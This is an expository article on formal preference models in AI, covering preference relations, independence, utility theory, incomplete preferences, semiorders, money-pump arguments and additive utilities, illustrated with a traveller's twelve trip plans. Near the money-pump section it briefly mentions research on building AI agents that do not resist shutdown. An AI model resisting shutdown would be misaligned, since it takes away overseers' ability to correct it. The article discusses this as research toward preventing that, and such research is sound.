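# Preference representation in AI: formal models of how agents choose among alternatives

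## What a preference model is and why it must be compact

A preference model is a formal description of which alternatives an agent would choose over others. The agent may be a person, a firm or a program, and the description may be a list of rankings, a set of rules, a formula that assigns scores or a trained neural network. Economists and philosophers studied preferences long before there were computers. Computer scientists took up the subject because software that chooses for someone often faces far more options than that person could look at, so it has to infer most of the preferences from a few statements or observations.

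Preference models have uses as varied as web recommenders, product configurators and Mars rovers (Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani, 2014, *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence*). Recommenders infer tastes from behaviour such as clicks and ratings. A configurator is software that lets a customer assemble a product, such as a car, from options. *Usability Analysis of Configurator User Interfaces with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists, as one design principle, showing the trade-offs between options so that customers discover what they prefer as they go. Planning programs work out sequences of actions. When no plan satisfies all of the user's preferences, they look for one that satisfies as many as possible, as *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) describes.

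*Ranking Methods for Skyline Queries* (2025) describes the "skyline" operator, which lets a database user mark some columns of a table as better when low and others as better when high. The query returns every row that no other row beats, where one row beats another if it is at least as good on all the marked columns and better on at least one. In a combinatorial auction, which sells many goods at once, bidders express preferences over bundles of goods. Developers of language models collect judgements about which of two answers is better, then use them to train a reward model, a network that scores the language model's outputs.

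### The vocabulary

An alternative is one complete option. An attribute is a feature on which alternatives differ, such as price or colour, and one value for each attribute describes an alternative. Other names are common. *An introduction to reasoning over qualitative multi-attribute preferences* (Nunes, Miles and colleagues, 2015) lists "actions", "records" and "tuples" for alternatives, and "variables" and "features" for attributes.

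Most of the formal work starts from a single relation, "at least as good as", written ≽. Ben Amor, Dubois and colleagues (2016), in *Graphical models for preference representation*, derive the other relations from it:

- The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not.
- The agent is indifferent between A and B, written A ∼ B, when both hold.
- A and B are incomparable when neither holds.

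A preference relation is complete if, for every pair of alternatives A and B, at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds, so no pair is incomparable. It is transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C. A complete and transitive relation over finitely many alternatives is a ranking, possibly with ties, and we can represent it by assigning a number to each alternative.

Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent has no strict preference. An indifferent agent has compared two alternatives and found them equally good, whereas incomparable alternatives are neither ranked nor judged equal. A comparison may also be missing because nobody has asked the agent to make it. In an example from UNSW lecture slides, a cheap Indian meal and a fancy Thai one are incomparable, while the comparison between Thai and Italian food is missing. Many formal models do not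 distinguish incomparable pairs from missing comparisons. Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, treat the whole relation as a state of knowledge about the decision maker, so an incomparable pair may be one that the person could rank immediately if asked.

Completeness is a convenient assumption in economics, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences points out, everyday decisions often don't require it. For example, a person who prefers one of five objects to each of the other four can choose it without ranking the other four.

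### A trip with twelve plans

Fargier and Mengin use a small holiday example, which they take over and extend from the work of Nic Wilson, whose *Computational techniques for a simple theory of conditional preferences* (2011) sets out a logic for statements of this sort. Slightly adapted, it goes as follows. A traveller has to decide when to leave (now or later), where to go (city 1, 2 or 3) and how to get there (plane or car). That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 plans. The traveller offers five statements:

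- (a) Now rather than later, whatever the city and the transport.
- (b) All else equal, city 3 rather than city 1, and city 1 rather than city 2.
- (c) If now, plane rather than car, all else equal.
- (d) If now, city 1 by plane rather than city 3 by car.
- (e) If later, car rather than plane, whatever the city.

A preference stated with "whatever" is much stronger than one stated with "all else equal". Under (a), leaving now for the worst city by car is better than leaving later for the best city by any transport. Statement (b) ranks two plans only if they have the same timing and transport. Most preferences that people voice in ordinary talk seem to be of the weaker sort. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson on buying furniture: someone who thinks a round table is better than a square one does not mean that every round table is better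 than every square one, whatever its height, wood or price.

Transitivity lets us compare trips that none of the five statements compares directly. For trips taken now, the traveller prefers flying to city 1 over flying to city 2, by (b), and flying to city 2 over driving there, by (c). The traveller therefore prefers flying to city 1 over driving to city 2. Comparing all the pairs in this way gives the following order, from best to worst.

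| Place | Plan | Why it stands there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | now, city 3, plane | best on every count |
| 2 | now, city 1, plane | below place 1 by (b) |
| 3 to 5 | now, city 3, car | below place 2 by (d) |
| 3 to 5 | now, city 1, car | below city 3 by car, by (b) |
| 3 to 5 | now, city 2, plane | below place 2 by (b); incomparable with the two car plans above |
| 6 | now, city 2, car | below city 1 by car, by (b), and below city 2 by plane, by (c) |
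| 7 | later, city 3, car | below every "now" plan by (a) |
| 8 | later, city 1, car | (b) |
| 9 | later, city 2, car | (b) |
| 10 | later, city 3, plane | below every "later" plan by car, by (e) |
| 11 | later, city 1, plane | (b) |
| 12 | later, city 2, plane | (b) |

Statements (a) to (e) determine the traveller's preference in 64 of the 66 pairs of plans. The other two pairs compare flying now to city 2 with driving now to city 3 and with driving now to city 1. No chain of statements connects the plans in either pair, in either direction. The traveller may well have a preference in both cases, but it does not follow from the five statements.

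### Why nobody can write the ranking out

Twelve alternatives have 12 × 11 × … × 1 = 479,001,600 strict rankings (rankings without ties). The five statements rule out all but three, which differ only in the position of the flight to city 2. Without such statements, a program would have to ask about pairs of alternatives. In the worst case, each answer rules out at most half of the remaining rankings, so no method of questioning can guarantee finding the right one in fewer than 29 answers.

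Asking about every pair is tedious but possible for a trip, but each further attribute multiplies the number of alternatives. Twenty yes-or-no attributes, a modest number for a car or a laptop, give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 alternatives and some 550 billion pairs. Even if the program uses transitivity to skip every question whose answer it can infer, it may need more than 19 million answers. The number of possible bundles in an auction grows at the same rate, so twenty goods form 1,048,576 bundles, counting the empty one. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) note in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* that stating a complete set of preferences quickly becomes more than bidders can manage as the number of goods rises.

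No notation can describe every ranking of a million alternatives compactly. The 19 million answers amount to 19 million bits of information, and there are too few shorter descriptions to give each ranking its own. A compact language therefore has to leave some rankings out or describe them at enormous length. It is useful only because real preferences tend to have regularities, and only if it fits those regularities. A language that fits can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), a study of how to set priorities for heart transplants, the procedure needed about 40 questions per participant on average, because the researchers assumed that each participant's preferences follow a weighted sum of the attributes.

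### Preferential independence

The regularity on which most compact models rest is preferential independence. Boutilier and colleagues define it for a set of attributes X and the set Y of all the remaining attributes. X is preferentially independent of Y if, for all values x₁, x₂ of X and all values y₁, y₂ of Y,

x₁y₁ ≽ x₂y₁ if and only if x₁y₂ ≽ x₂y₂.

The ranking of the X values is the same whatever values the other attributes are fixed at, so an interviewer can ask for that ranking once and reuse it in every case.

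City passes this test because the traveller prefers city 3 to city 1 and city 1 to city 2 under all four combinations of timing and transport. Timing also passes, since the traveller prefers leaving now to leaving later in all six combinations of city and transport. Transport fails because the traveller would rather fly when leaving now but drive when leaving later. The preference over transport therefore depends on timing, but not the reverse. Ben Amor and colleagues stress that preferential independence is in general not symmetric, unlike independence in probability theory.

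Transport does satisfy a weaker condition. Suppose the attributes are split into three groups, X, Y and Z, and the values z of Z are fixed. X is conditionally preferentially independent of Y given z if, for all values of X and Y, x₁y₁z ≽ x₂y₁z holds exactly when x₁y₂z ≽ x₂y₂z does. Once the timing is fixed, the traveller's choice between plane and car is the same for every city, so transport is conditionally independent of city given timing. Two small rankings, one for now and one for later, therefore replace six. The saving is much larger with twenty yes-or-no attributes. If the preference on each attribute depends on at most two others, four entries per attribute are enough, for a total of 80.

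Independence does not settle trade-offs between attributes. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, an agent prefers a₁ to a₂ on one attribute and b₁ to b₂ on another, each independently of the other. The combination a₁b₁ is best and a₂b₂ is worst, but if a₁b₁ is unavailable, the two rankings do not determine whether to choose a₁b₂ or a₂b₁. The traveller faces this problem if the flights to city 3 sell out. The traveller prefers city 3 according to statement (b) and the plane according to (c), so the extra statement (d) is needed to rank flying to city 1 above driving to city 3.

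### Choosing a language, and what to ask of it

A representation language determines which kinds of statements a model may contain. *Preference Handling in Combinatorial Domains* (Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues, 2008) gives criteria for judging such languages, four of which come up often.

Expressiveness concerns which preference relations a language can describe. A language that allows only rankings of single attributes, all else equal, cannot express (d), because (d) changes city and transport together. Succinctness concerns how long the descriptions are. One language is at least as succinct as another if it can describe everything the other can with descriptions that are at most polynomially longer (roughly, no longer than a fixed power of the original length). The third criterion is the computing time needed to answer questions from a model, and the fourth is the effort of elicitation,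 or obtaining the preferences. Chevaleyre and colleagues add a fifth, how closely the language resembles the way people think about their preferences, and concede that it is harder to assess.

These criteria conflict. The most general language that Fargier and Mengin study can express any reflexive and transitive relation, because a user can list the relation's pairs one at a time. But such a list is impractically long for a million alternatives, and answering questions in this language can be very slow.

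Preferences can also be hard to elicit because people may not have formed them yet. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine travel agents for *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, and found that preferences emerged and shifted while people planned. The agents probed for these preferences, while the AI tools that the travellers tried often went straight to an itinerary. The sample is small, and the travellers' sessions date from the summer of 2024, so the finding about the tools may well be out of date. The finding about people is harder to dismiss, and it means that five statements like the traveller's are more likely to emerge during planning than before it.

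People use a preference model for three basic tasks. The first is finding the best alternative, which in the trip example is flying now to city 3. If some plans are unavailable, there may be no single best plan. With the flights to cities 1 and 3 sold out, for example, flying now to city 2 and driving now to city 3 are both undominated, meaning that no available plan beats them. The second task is comparing two given alternatives, which researchers call a dominance query. The third is ordering a list of plans so that none appears above a plan that the model ranks higher. Flying now to city 2, driving now to city 1 and driving later to city 3 can be ordered in two ways, because the first two plans are incomparable.

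How long a computer needs for such questions is a matter for complexity theory, which sorts problems by how the work grows with the length of the input. The input here is the compact description, perhaps a page of statements, and not the million alternatives behind it, so a program that runs through every alternative is already too slow. Three terms recur:

- P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that a fixed power of the input's length bounds the number of steps.
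- A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is among the hardest that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the program runs.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* entry illustrates NP with a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a painstaking search to solve but only a glance to check. Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* entry calls this conjecture perhaps the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly on every input. For many preference languages, comparing two alternatives or finding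 the best one is NP-hard, which is a problem for a product configurator that must respond while a customer waits. Fargier and Mengin address this by translating the model beforehand into another language that may take much more space but allows quick answers.

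## Choosing between numbers, rankings and partial orders

Before picking a representation language, a designer has to decide whether the program must rank every pair of alternatives, and whether it needs only their order or also the sizes of the differences between them. A program that lists trips from best to worst needs only the order, but one that decides whether to risk a tight connection also needs the sizes, because it has to weigh how much the traveller would gain by catching the second flight against how much they would lose by missing it.

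### When a score can stand for a ranking

A utility function u gives each alternative a number such that A ≽ B holds exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). Any two numbers are comparable, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so only a complete and transitive relation can have a utility function. For finitely many alternatives, completeness and transitivity are also sufficient, because we can score each alternative by counting the alternatives it is at least as good as, including itself. In a strict ranking of the twelve trips, the best trip scores 12 and the worst scores 1.

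Counting fails for infinitely many alternatives, but a variant works if the set is countable, meaning that we can list its members as A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. Using a list in any order, we give the alternative at position n the weight 1/2ⁿ and score each alternative A by the total weight of the alternatives it beats. The weights sum to 1, so every score is finite. If A ≻ B, then A beats everything that B beats as well as B itself, so A scores higher. If A ∼ B, the two beat the same alternatives, so they score the same.

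Completeness and transitivity do not guarantee a utility function when the set of alternatives is uncountable, as the set of all pairs of real numbers is. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in the 1950s that a complete and transitive relation has a utility function if there is a countable set of alternatives that contains, for every pair with A ≻ B, a D such that A ≽ D ≽ B.

The lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers does not meet this condition. It ranks pairs by their first number and uses the second only to break ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* credits Debreu with the result that this order has no utility function. A short argument establishes it:

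1. Suppose that there is a utility function u. For every real number x, the pair (x, 1) beats (x, 0), so u(x, 1) > u(x, 0).
2. At least one rational number lies between these two utilities. Choose one and call it q(x).
3. If y > x, then (y, 0) beats (x, 1), because the first number decides. Hence u(y, 0) > u(x, 1), and so q(y) > q(x).
4. Different real numbers therefore receive different rational numbers. But the real numbers are uncountable and the rational numbers are countable, so this is impossible, and u cannot exist.

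This problem seldom arises in software, because a computer stores only finitely many values. If both attributes take whole numbers from 0 to 9, the score 10x₁ + x₂ represents the lexicographic order. The encyclopedia's main entry on preferences mistakenly places the problem in finite sets too. Whether people's priorities are lexicographic is a separate question, which comes up again with languages based on the importance of attributes.

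### Ordinal scores and gambles

If u represents a ranking, so does any increasing transformation of u, such as 2u or u³. Utility of this kind is called ordinal, because only the order of the numbers has meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure that quantity accurately and that economists should make do with ordinal comparisons.

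Ordinal scores are enough for picking the best available trip but not for choosing under risk. Suppose the traveller can book a confirmed flight to city 1 or buy a standby fare. With the standby fare, the traveller is equally likely to fly to city 3, which they like better than the trip to city 1, or to have to drive to city 2, which they like less. The three sets of scores below all represent the same ranking of the three trips.

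| City 3 by plane | City 1 by plane | City 2 by car | Average score of the standby fare | Higher average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | tie |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 5.5 | standby fare |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 5.5 | confirmed flight |

The ranking gives no reason to use one row rather than another, so it cannot settle the choice.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem in the 1940s by starting from preferences over the gambles themselves. A lottery, in their sense, is a list of alternatives with a probability for each. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which gives proofs of their theorem in a form that a computer can check, groups the requirements under order, continuity and independence. In full they are:

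- Order: the relation is complete and transitive, now over lotteries.
- Continuity: for any lotteries P, Q and R, if P ≻ Q ≻ R, then some mixture of P and R is better than Q, and some other mixture of P and R is worse than Q. In both mixtures, P and R have probabilities above zero.
- Independence: P ≽ Q holds exactly when a mixture of P with any third lottery R is at least as good as the mixture of Q with R in the same proportions.

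A relation satisfies all three exactly when there is a utility function u on the alternatives such that P ≽ Q if and only if the expected utility of P (the average of the utilities, weighted by probability) is at least that of Q. The only other functions that do this have the form a·u + b with a > 0. The scale and the zero point are therefore arbitrary, as they are for temperature in degrees Celsius, but ratios of utility differences are not.

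We can find the traveller's utilities by assigning 1 to the flight to city 3 and 0 to the drive to city 2, then varying the odds of the standby fare until the traveller is indifferent between it and the confirmed flight. If that happens when the chance of city 3 is 0.8, the flight to city 1 has utility 0.8. The fare with even odds has an expected utility of only 0.5, so the traveller should turn it down. The difference in utility between the drive to city 2 and the flight to city 1 is four times the difference between the two flights, on any permitted scale. But ratios of the utilities themselves depend on the scale, so we can't conclude that city 1 is 80 per cent as good as city 3. Multiplying all three utilities by ten and adding five gives 15, 13 and 5, and 13 is about 87 per cent of 15.

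The four-to-one ratio describes which gambles the traveller would accept and does not measure enjoyment. It is only as reliable as the axioms, and the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between gambles, suggests that many people violate the independence axiom.

### Leaving some pairs unranked

Both kinds of utility assume completeness. Robert Aumann, quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026), called it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. He thought all the axioms were inaccurate as descriptions of real life, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for rational agents.

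The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of incomplete preferences by how they could be completed. Some can be completed in only one way, as when the traveller has a ranking but has not yet worked it out. Others could be completed in several ways, with nothing yet to determine which. A third kind cannot be completed because the person has no common measure for what is at stake, as in the entry's example of a choice between the destruction of the pyramids of Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. A program can complete the first kind by asking the person. If it presses for an answer in the other cases, it may get one that the person would later reject.

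A single utility function cannot represent an incomplete relation, because it ranks or ties every pair of alternatives. Aumann instead used a function that preserves the existing preferences: if A ≻ B then u(A) > u(B), and if A ∼ B then u(A) = u(B). If an available alternative maximises u, no other available alternative is preferred to it. But Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) point out in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that we cannot recover the original relation from u, because we cannot tell which of its rankings were in the relation and which it added.

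They use a set of utility functions instead. A ≽ B holds exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high a score as B. If the functions disagree, the pair is incomparable. The traveller's five statements need only two functions, which differ on three of the twelve plans:

| Plan | First function | Second function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| now, city 3, plane | 12 | 12 |
| now, city 1, plane | 11 | 11 |
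| now, city 2, plane | 10 | 8 |
| now, city 3, car | 9 | 10 |
| now, city 1, car | 8 | 9 |
| now, city 2, car | 7 | 7 |

The six later plans score 6 down to 1 on both. The functions differ only on the two pairs that the statements leave open. On a finite set, the number of functions needed is at most the size of the largest group of mutually incomparable alternatives. The skyline operator for databases uses the same principle, with one function for each marked column. A set of functions can also represent the preferences of a family planning a trip, with one function for each member.

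For gambles, Dubra and colleagues prove that independence and a slightly strengthened continuity axiom guarantee such a representation by a set of expected utility functions if the set of prizes is compact, as every finite set is. Two sets of functions represent the same relation exactly when they generate the same larger set once we add constants, positive multiples, sums and limits. For a single function, this leaves the usual freedom to choose its scale and zero point. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had foreseen a theory of this sort but found it "more complicated and less satisfactory" and did not develop it. Leonetti (2025) showed that the corresponding result fails for uncountable sets of outcomes, answering a question that Dubra and colleagues had left open.

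A set of utility functions is useful when an interview stops early. Suppose the traveller can say only that the break-even chance for the standby fare is between 0.6 and 0.9. The model keeps every utility function that gives the flight to city 1 a value in that range. Under all of them, the flight is better than a standby fare with a 0.5 chance of city 3 and worse than one with a 0.95 chance. At 0.75, the better option depends on which utility function is used, so the program should ask again or leave the choice to the traveller.

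A common test for incomparability is to improve one of the alternatives slightly. If two trips are exactly equal in value, a one-euro discount on either should make the traveller prefer it. If the traveller still has no preference, the trips were probably not equal. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They conclude that these arguments need not show any obstacle to rational choice.

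### Differences too small to notice

The discount test can mislead, because the traveller may not care about one euro. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between fares that differ by up to €20. The traveller is then indifferent between €100 and €115, and between €115 and €130, but prefers €100 to €130. This indifference is not transitive, so no ordinary utility function fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a more extreme example with 1,000 cups of coffee, each containing one more grain of sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but anyone can tell the first cup from the last.

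The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a model for this in 1956, the semiorder. It keeps one number per alternative and adds a threshold δ > 0, the just-noticeable difference:

A ≻ B if and only if u(A) − u(B) > δ.

Strict preference remains transitive, since two noticeable steps in the same direction add up to a noticeable one. For finitely many alternatives, a complete relation has a representation of this form exactly when it meets two conditions for all A, B, C and D:

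- If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ D or D ≻ C. A and C are more than two thresholds apart, so D cannot be within one threshold of both.
- If A ≻ B and C ≻ D, then A ≻ D or C ≻ B. Whichever of A and C has the higher utility is noticeably better than both B and D.

The threshold may also vary between alternatives. Each alternative then gets an interval instead of a number, and A ≻ B holds when A's interval lies entirely above B's. These relations only need to satisfy the condition on A ≻ B and C ≻ D.

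### The money pump and transitivity

The best-known argument that preferences ought to be transitive is that a dealer could exploit someone whose preferences are not. In the encyclopedia's version, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap to a preferred stamp. If the collector starts with A, the dealer can swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. The collector then has the original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle.

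This assumes that the collector will always pay something for a preferred stamp, whatever has gone before. It also assumes a collector who never looks ahead. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, grants that foresight defeats the standard pump. A collector who knows the whole plan can work out that accepting B will end with paying to get A back, and so stops at C. Gustafsson therefore uses a different sequence, in which the collector again starts with A:

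1. The dealer offers to go away for a small fee, leaving the collector with A.
2. If the collector refuses, the dealer offers B for A.
3. If the collector refuses again, the dealer offers C for A.

The collector reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would accept C. At the second offer, the choice is therefore between B and C, and the collector would take B. At the first offer, the choice is between B and keeping A for a fee. The collector prefers A to B and so pays, although refusing all three offers would have kept A for free. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, stress that pumps of this kind avoid a weakness of earlier ones, which assumed that the agent would still trust its own rationality even after choosing irrationally.

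The argument against strict cycles seems to me fairly strong for an agent that really would trade in this way. It does not reach the semiorder, which has no cycles of strict preference. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that the classic pump leaves out every failure of transitivity except such cycles. To cover the rest, Gustafsson turns the alternatives into gambles. Applied to the three fares, with a die to decide which one the traveller pays, the construction looks like this:

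| Gamble | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G₁ | €130 | €115 | €100 |
| G₂ | €115 | €100 | €130 |
| G₃ | €100 | €130 | €115 |

In a column-by-column comparison, G₁ is as good as G₂ in two cases and noticeably better in the third. By the same reasoning, G₂ beats G₃ and G₃ beats G₁, so the traveller's preferences form a cycle after all. This reasoning depends on the dominance principle that a gamble is better overall if it is at least as good in every case and better in one. But all three gambles offer the same chances of the same fares. A traveller with a threshold can sensibly call them equal and reject the principle, at least where differences too small to notice individually can add up.

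### The case for completeness

Gustafsson also offers a money pump against incomplete preferences. Suppose that the traveller holds a ticket for the flight to city 2, which is incomparable with the drive to city 3, and that a fee of €5 or €10 on either trip does not change this. A trader announces four offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the dealings:

1. Keep the flight and pay €5.
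2. Keep the flight and pay €10.
3. Swap the flight for the drive, free of charge.
4. Swap the flight for the drive and pay €5.

At the fourth offer the traveller has no preference and might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could therefore lead to paying for the drive, but not to anything the traveller prefers to the free drive, so a cautious traveller would accept it. The second offer is then a choice between the flight less €10 and the free drive, which are incomparable, so the traveller might accept. Refusing the first offer could thus cost €10 instead of €5, and could not lead to anything the traveller prefers to the flight less €5. The cautious traveller therefore accepts the first offer and pays €5 for a flight they could have had free by refusing all four offers.

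By Gustafsson's own count, this argument relies on ten assumptions. The most contested is that a choice may depend only on the options still available. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, drops this assumption and proposes that agents with incomplete preferences never pick an acceptable plan that is worse than another acceptable plan that was available earlier. A traveller who follows this rule and has refused the free drive will not later pay for it, and one who has refused to pay €5 will not pay €10, so refusing every offer is safe. Petersen proves that such agents avoid sure losses under certainty and, with some further conditions, under uncertainty. Gustafsson replies that an option already given up is a sunk cost. This has some force as a point about rationality, but it need not trouble a designer much, since a program can record what it has refused and use that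 record to choose between alternatives it does not rank.

Petersen defended a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley to use incomplete preferences to build AI agents that do not resist being shut down. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley objects to treating the conclusions of money-pump arguments as theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that many decision theorists ask only that an agent's preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that they could be extended to a complete and coherent ranking without changing any of them. The traveller's five statements pass this test, since three strict rankings fit them.

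Some also worry that completeness is impractical because nobody can hold an opinion on a million alternatives. Gustafsson replies that completeness requires only a method for ranking any pair on demand, just as a calculator can add two numbers without storing every sum. Compact preference models provide such a method, but it may be slow. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can tractably make the choices that the rationality axioms require.

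The two debates are connected. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational agents may have incomplete preferences. On balance, a designer has good reason to rule out strict cycles in a model that guides an agent's choices, but much weaker reason to require it to rank every pair of alternatives. A model meant only to predict people's choices may also have to allow cycles, since some people's choices contain them.

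### A procedure, and a warning sign

For a new application, the following order of questions works well:

1. Check whether the program will choose between options with uncertain results. If so, ask about gambles and build a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. If not, an order will do, and nobody should average its scores.
2. Check what the program has to return. A shortlist is compatible with a partial order or a set of utility functions. If the program must return one plan, it still does not need a complete ranking, only a rule for picking among the undominated plans.
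3. For each important pair that remains unranked, ask the person once. If the answer is "I can't say", record it as such and not as a tie.
4. If small differences do not matter to the person, add a threshold.

The clearest sign of a wrong choice is a model that ranks pairs the agent has said nothing about. A single score for the twelve plans may place the flight to city 2 above the drive to city 3, and a booking program would then recommend the flight as though the traveller had asked for it. A modeller can find such cases by checking whether each ranking in a sample follows from the agent's statements or from an assumption the agent has accepted, such as preferential independence. Any ranking that follows from neither is a guess. It can be a reasonable default, but the program should label it as a guess.

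The data for training language models often make this check impossible. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers generally require raters to prefer one of two answers and do not let them call the answers incomparable. Even a forced choice can reveal which way a rater leans, so the paper's conclusion that current alignment procedures are "flawed from the start" is too sweeping. But when the data contain only forced choices, nobody can tell from a single comparison whether the rater preferred the chosen answer or picked it only because a choice was required.

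## Scoring each attribute separately and adding up

An additive utility gives every value of every attribute its own score and rates an alternative by the sum:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

An additive model needs very few numbers. Twenty yes-or-no attributes need only twenty scores, because we can set the score of each attribute's worse value to zero. The twelve trips need four scores. According to *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012), additive models are by far the most common structured utilities in practice. But they can't represent preferences in which one attribute changes what another is worth, such as those of the traveller, for whom the timing changes what a flight is worth.

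### The procedure, applied to the trip

1. List the attributes and the range of each, from the worst value on offer to the best. The trip has timing (later to now), city (city 2 to city 3) and transport (car to plane).
2. Test preferential independence by asking for reversals. For each attribute, and for each group of attributes, ask whether the person's ranking of its values would ever change if something else about the alternative changed. The traveller would report one reversal, from plane to car when leaving later. Suppose, though, that the interviewer asks only about trips that leave now and misses it.
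3. Score the values within each attribute, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Only city has a value in between. The traveller puts city 1 a little above halfway, at about 0.57.
4. Set the weights by comparing swings, a swing being the change from an attribute's worst value to its best. The person imagines an alternative that is worst on everything, picks the swing they would most like to make and gives it some points, usually 100. They then give the other swings points in proportion. Starting from 80 to keep the numbers round, the traveller gives 80 to timing and then, for a trip that leaves now, 35 to city and 25 to transport.
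5. Multiply each value's score by its attribute's weight and add up.
6. Check the totals against direct comparisons that played no part in the scoring.

The scores are therefore 80 for now and 0 for later; 35, 20 and 0 for cities 3, 1 and 2; and 25 for the plane and 0 for the car. They give these totals:

| | Now, plane | Now, car | Later, plane | Later, car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City 3 | 140 | 115 | 60 | 35 |
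| City 1 | 125 | 100 | 45 | 20 |
| City 2 | 105 | 80 | 25 | 0 |

The model satisfies statement (d) for trips that leave now, since flying to city 1 scores 125 and driving to city 3 scores 115. It also satisfies statement (a), because changing the timing from "later" to "now" adds 80 points and the other two attributes together can add at most 60. The worst "now" plan therefore scores higher than the best "later" one.

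The five statements left two pairs unranked, and the model ranks both. It puts driving to city 3 above flying to city 2, which follows from step 4, where the traveller gave the city swing more points than the transport swing. It also puts flying to city 2 above driving to city 1, by 105 to 100. Nobody asked the traveller about that pair, and a five-point gap between rough judgements is weak evidence for that ranking.

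### Why no scores fit the later trips

Under statement (e), the traveller would rather drive than fly when leaving later, whatever the city. The model gets eight of the nine comparisons between a later flight and a later drive wrong. If every "now" plan sold out, it would recommend flying to city 3, which the traveller ranks fourth of the six remaining plans.

Different scores would not help. By statement (c), flying to city 3 now beats driving there now, so

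u(now) + u(city 3) + u(plane) > u(now) + u(city 3) + u(car),

and therefore u(plane) > u(car). The same subtraction for later trips gives u(car) > u(plane). No pair of numbers satisfies both. The standard swing question would have exposed the problem, because it starts from driving later to city 2, and from there the traveller would not want to exchange the car for the plane.

Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, report that many authors blame such failures on badly chosen attributes. Here we could replace transport with an attribute that records whether the transport suits the timing. That works only because the new attribute combines a judgement about transport and timing without showing it. The models in the next section score such combinations explicitly.

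### When an additive utility exists

Conjoint measurement is the theory of when separate scores can represent a ranking, and of how to find them. It uses a difference on one attribute as a measuring stick for another. In an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot, a consultant choosing an office would accept a commute of 25 minutes instead of 20 if the share of clients nearby rose from 70 to 78 per cent. Starting from 78 per cent, the same five extra minutes would require a rise to 88. The steps from 70 to 78 and from 78 to 88 are therefore worth the same, so we can score the three levels 0, 1 and 2. More questions of this kind extend the scale, and one of its steps can then be used to measure commuting time.

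If at least three attributes matter to the person, an additive utility exists under these conditions:

- The preference relation is complete and transitive.
- The attributes are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that every group of them is preferentially independent of the rest.
- If one value of an attribute makes an alternative at least as good as some target and another makes it at most as good, then some value makes it exactly as good (restricted solvability).
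- Equal steps on an attribute, if there are enough of them, eventually pass any value (the Archimedean condition).

Debreu published a theorem of this kind in 1960, and Luce and the statistician John Tukey published another in 1964. In *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013) give the version from the 1971 textbook by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky. The scores are unique except that we can multiply all of them by the same positive number and add a constant to each attribute's scores.

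Each attribute can meet the second condition on its own while a group of attributes fails it. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, describe a school that values science and ranks students by their marks in mathematics, physics and languages. Between two students with 40 in mathematics, it prefers the one with 90 in physics and 60 in languages to the one with 60 in physics and 90 in languages. If both have 80 in mathematics, it prefers the student with the higher languages mark. Higher marks are better in every subject, so each subject meets the condition on its own, but physics and languages fail it as a pair because the trade-off between them depends on the mathematics mark.

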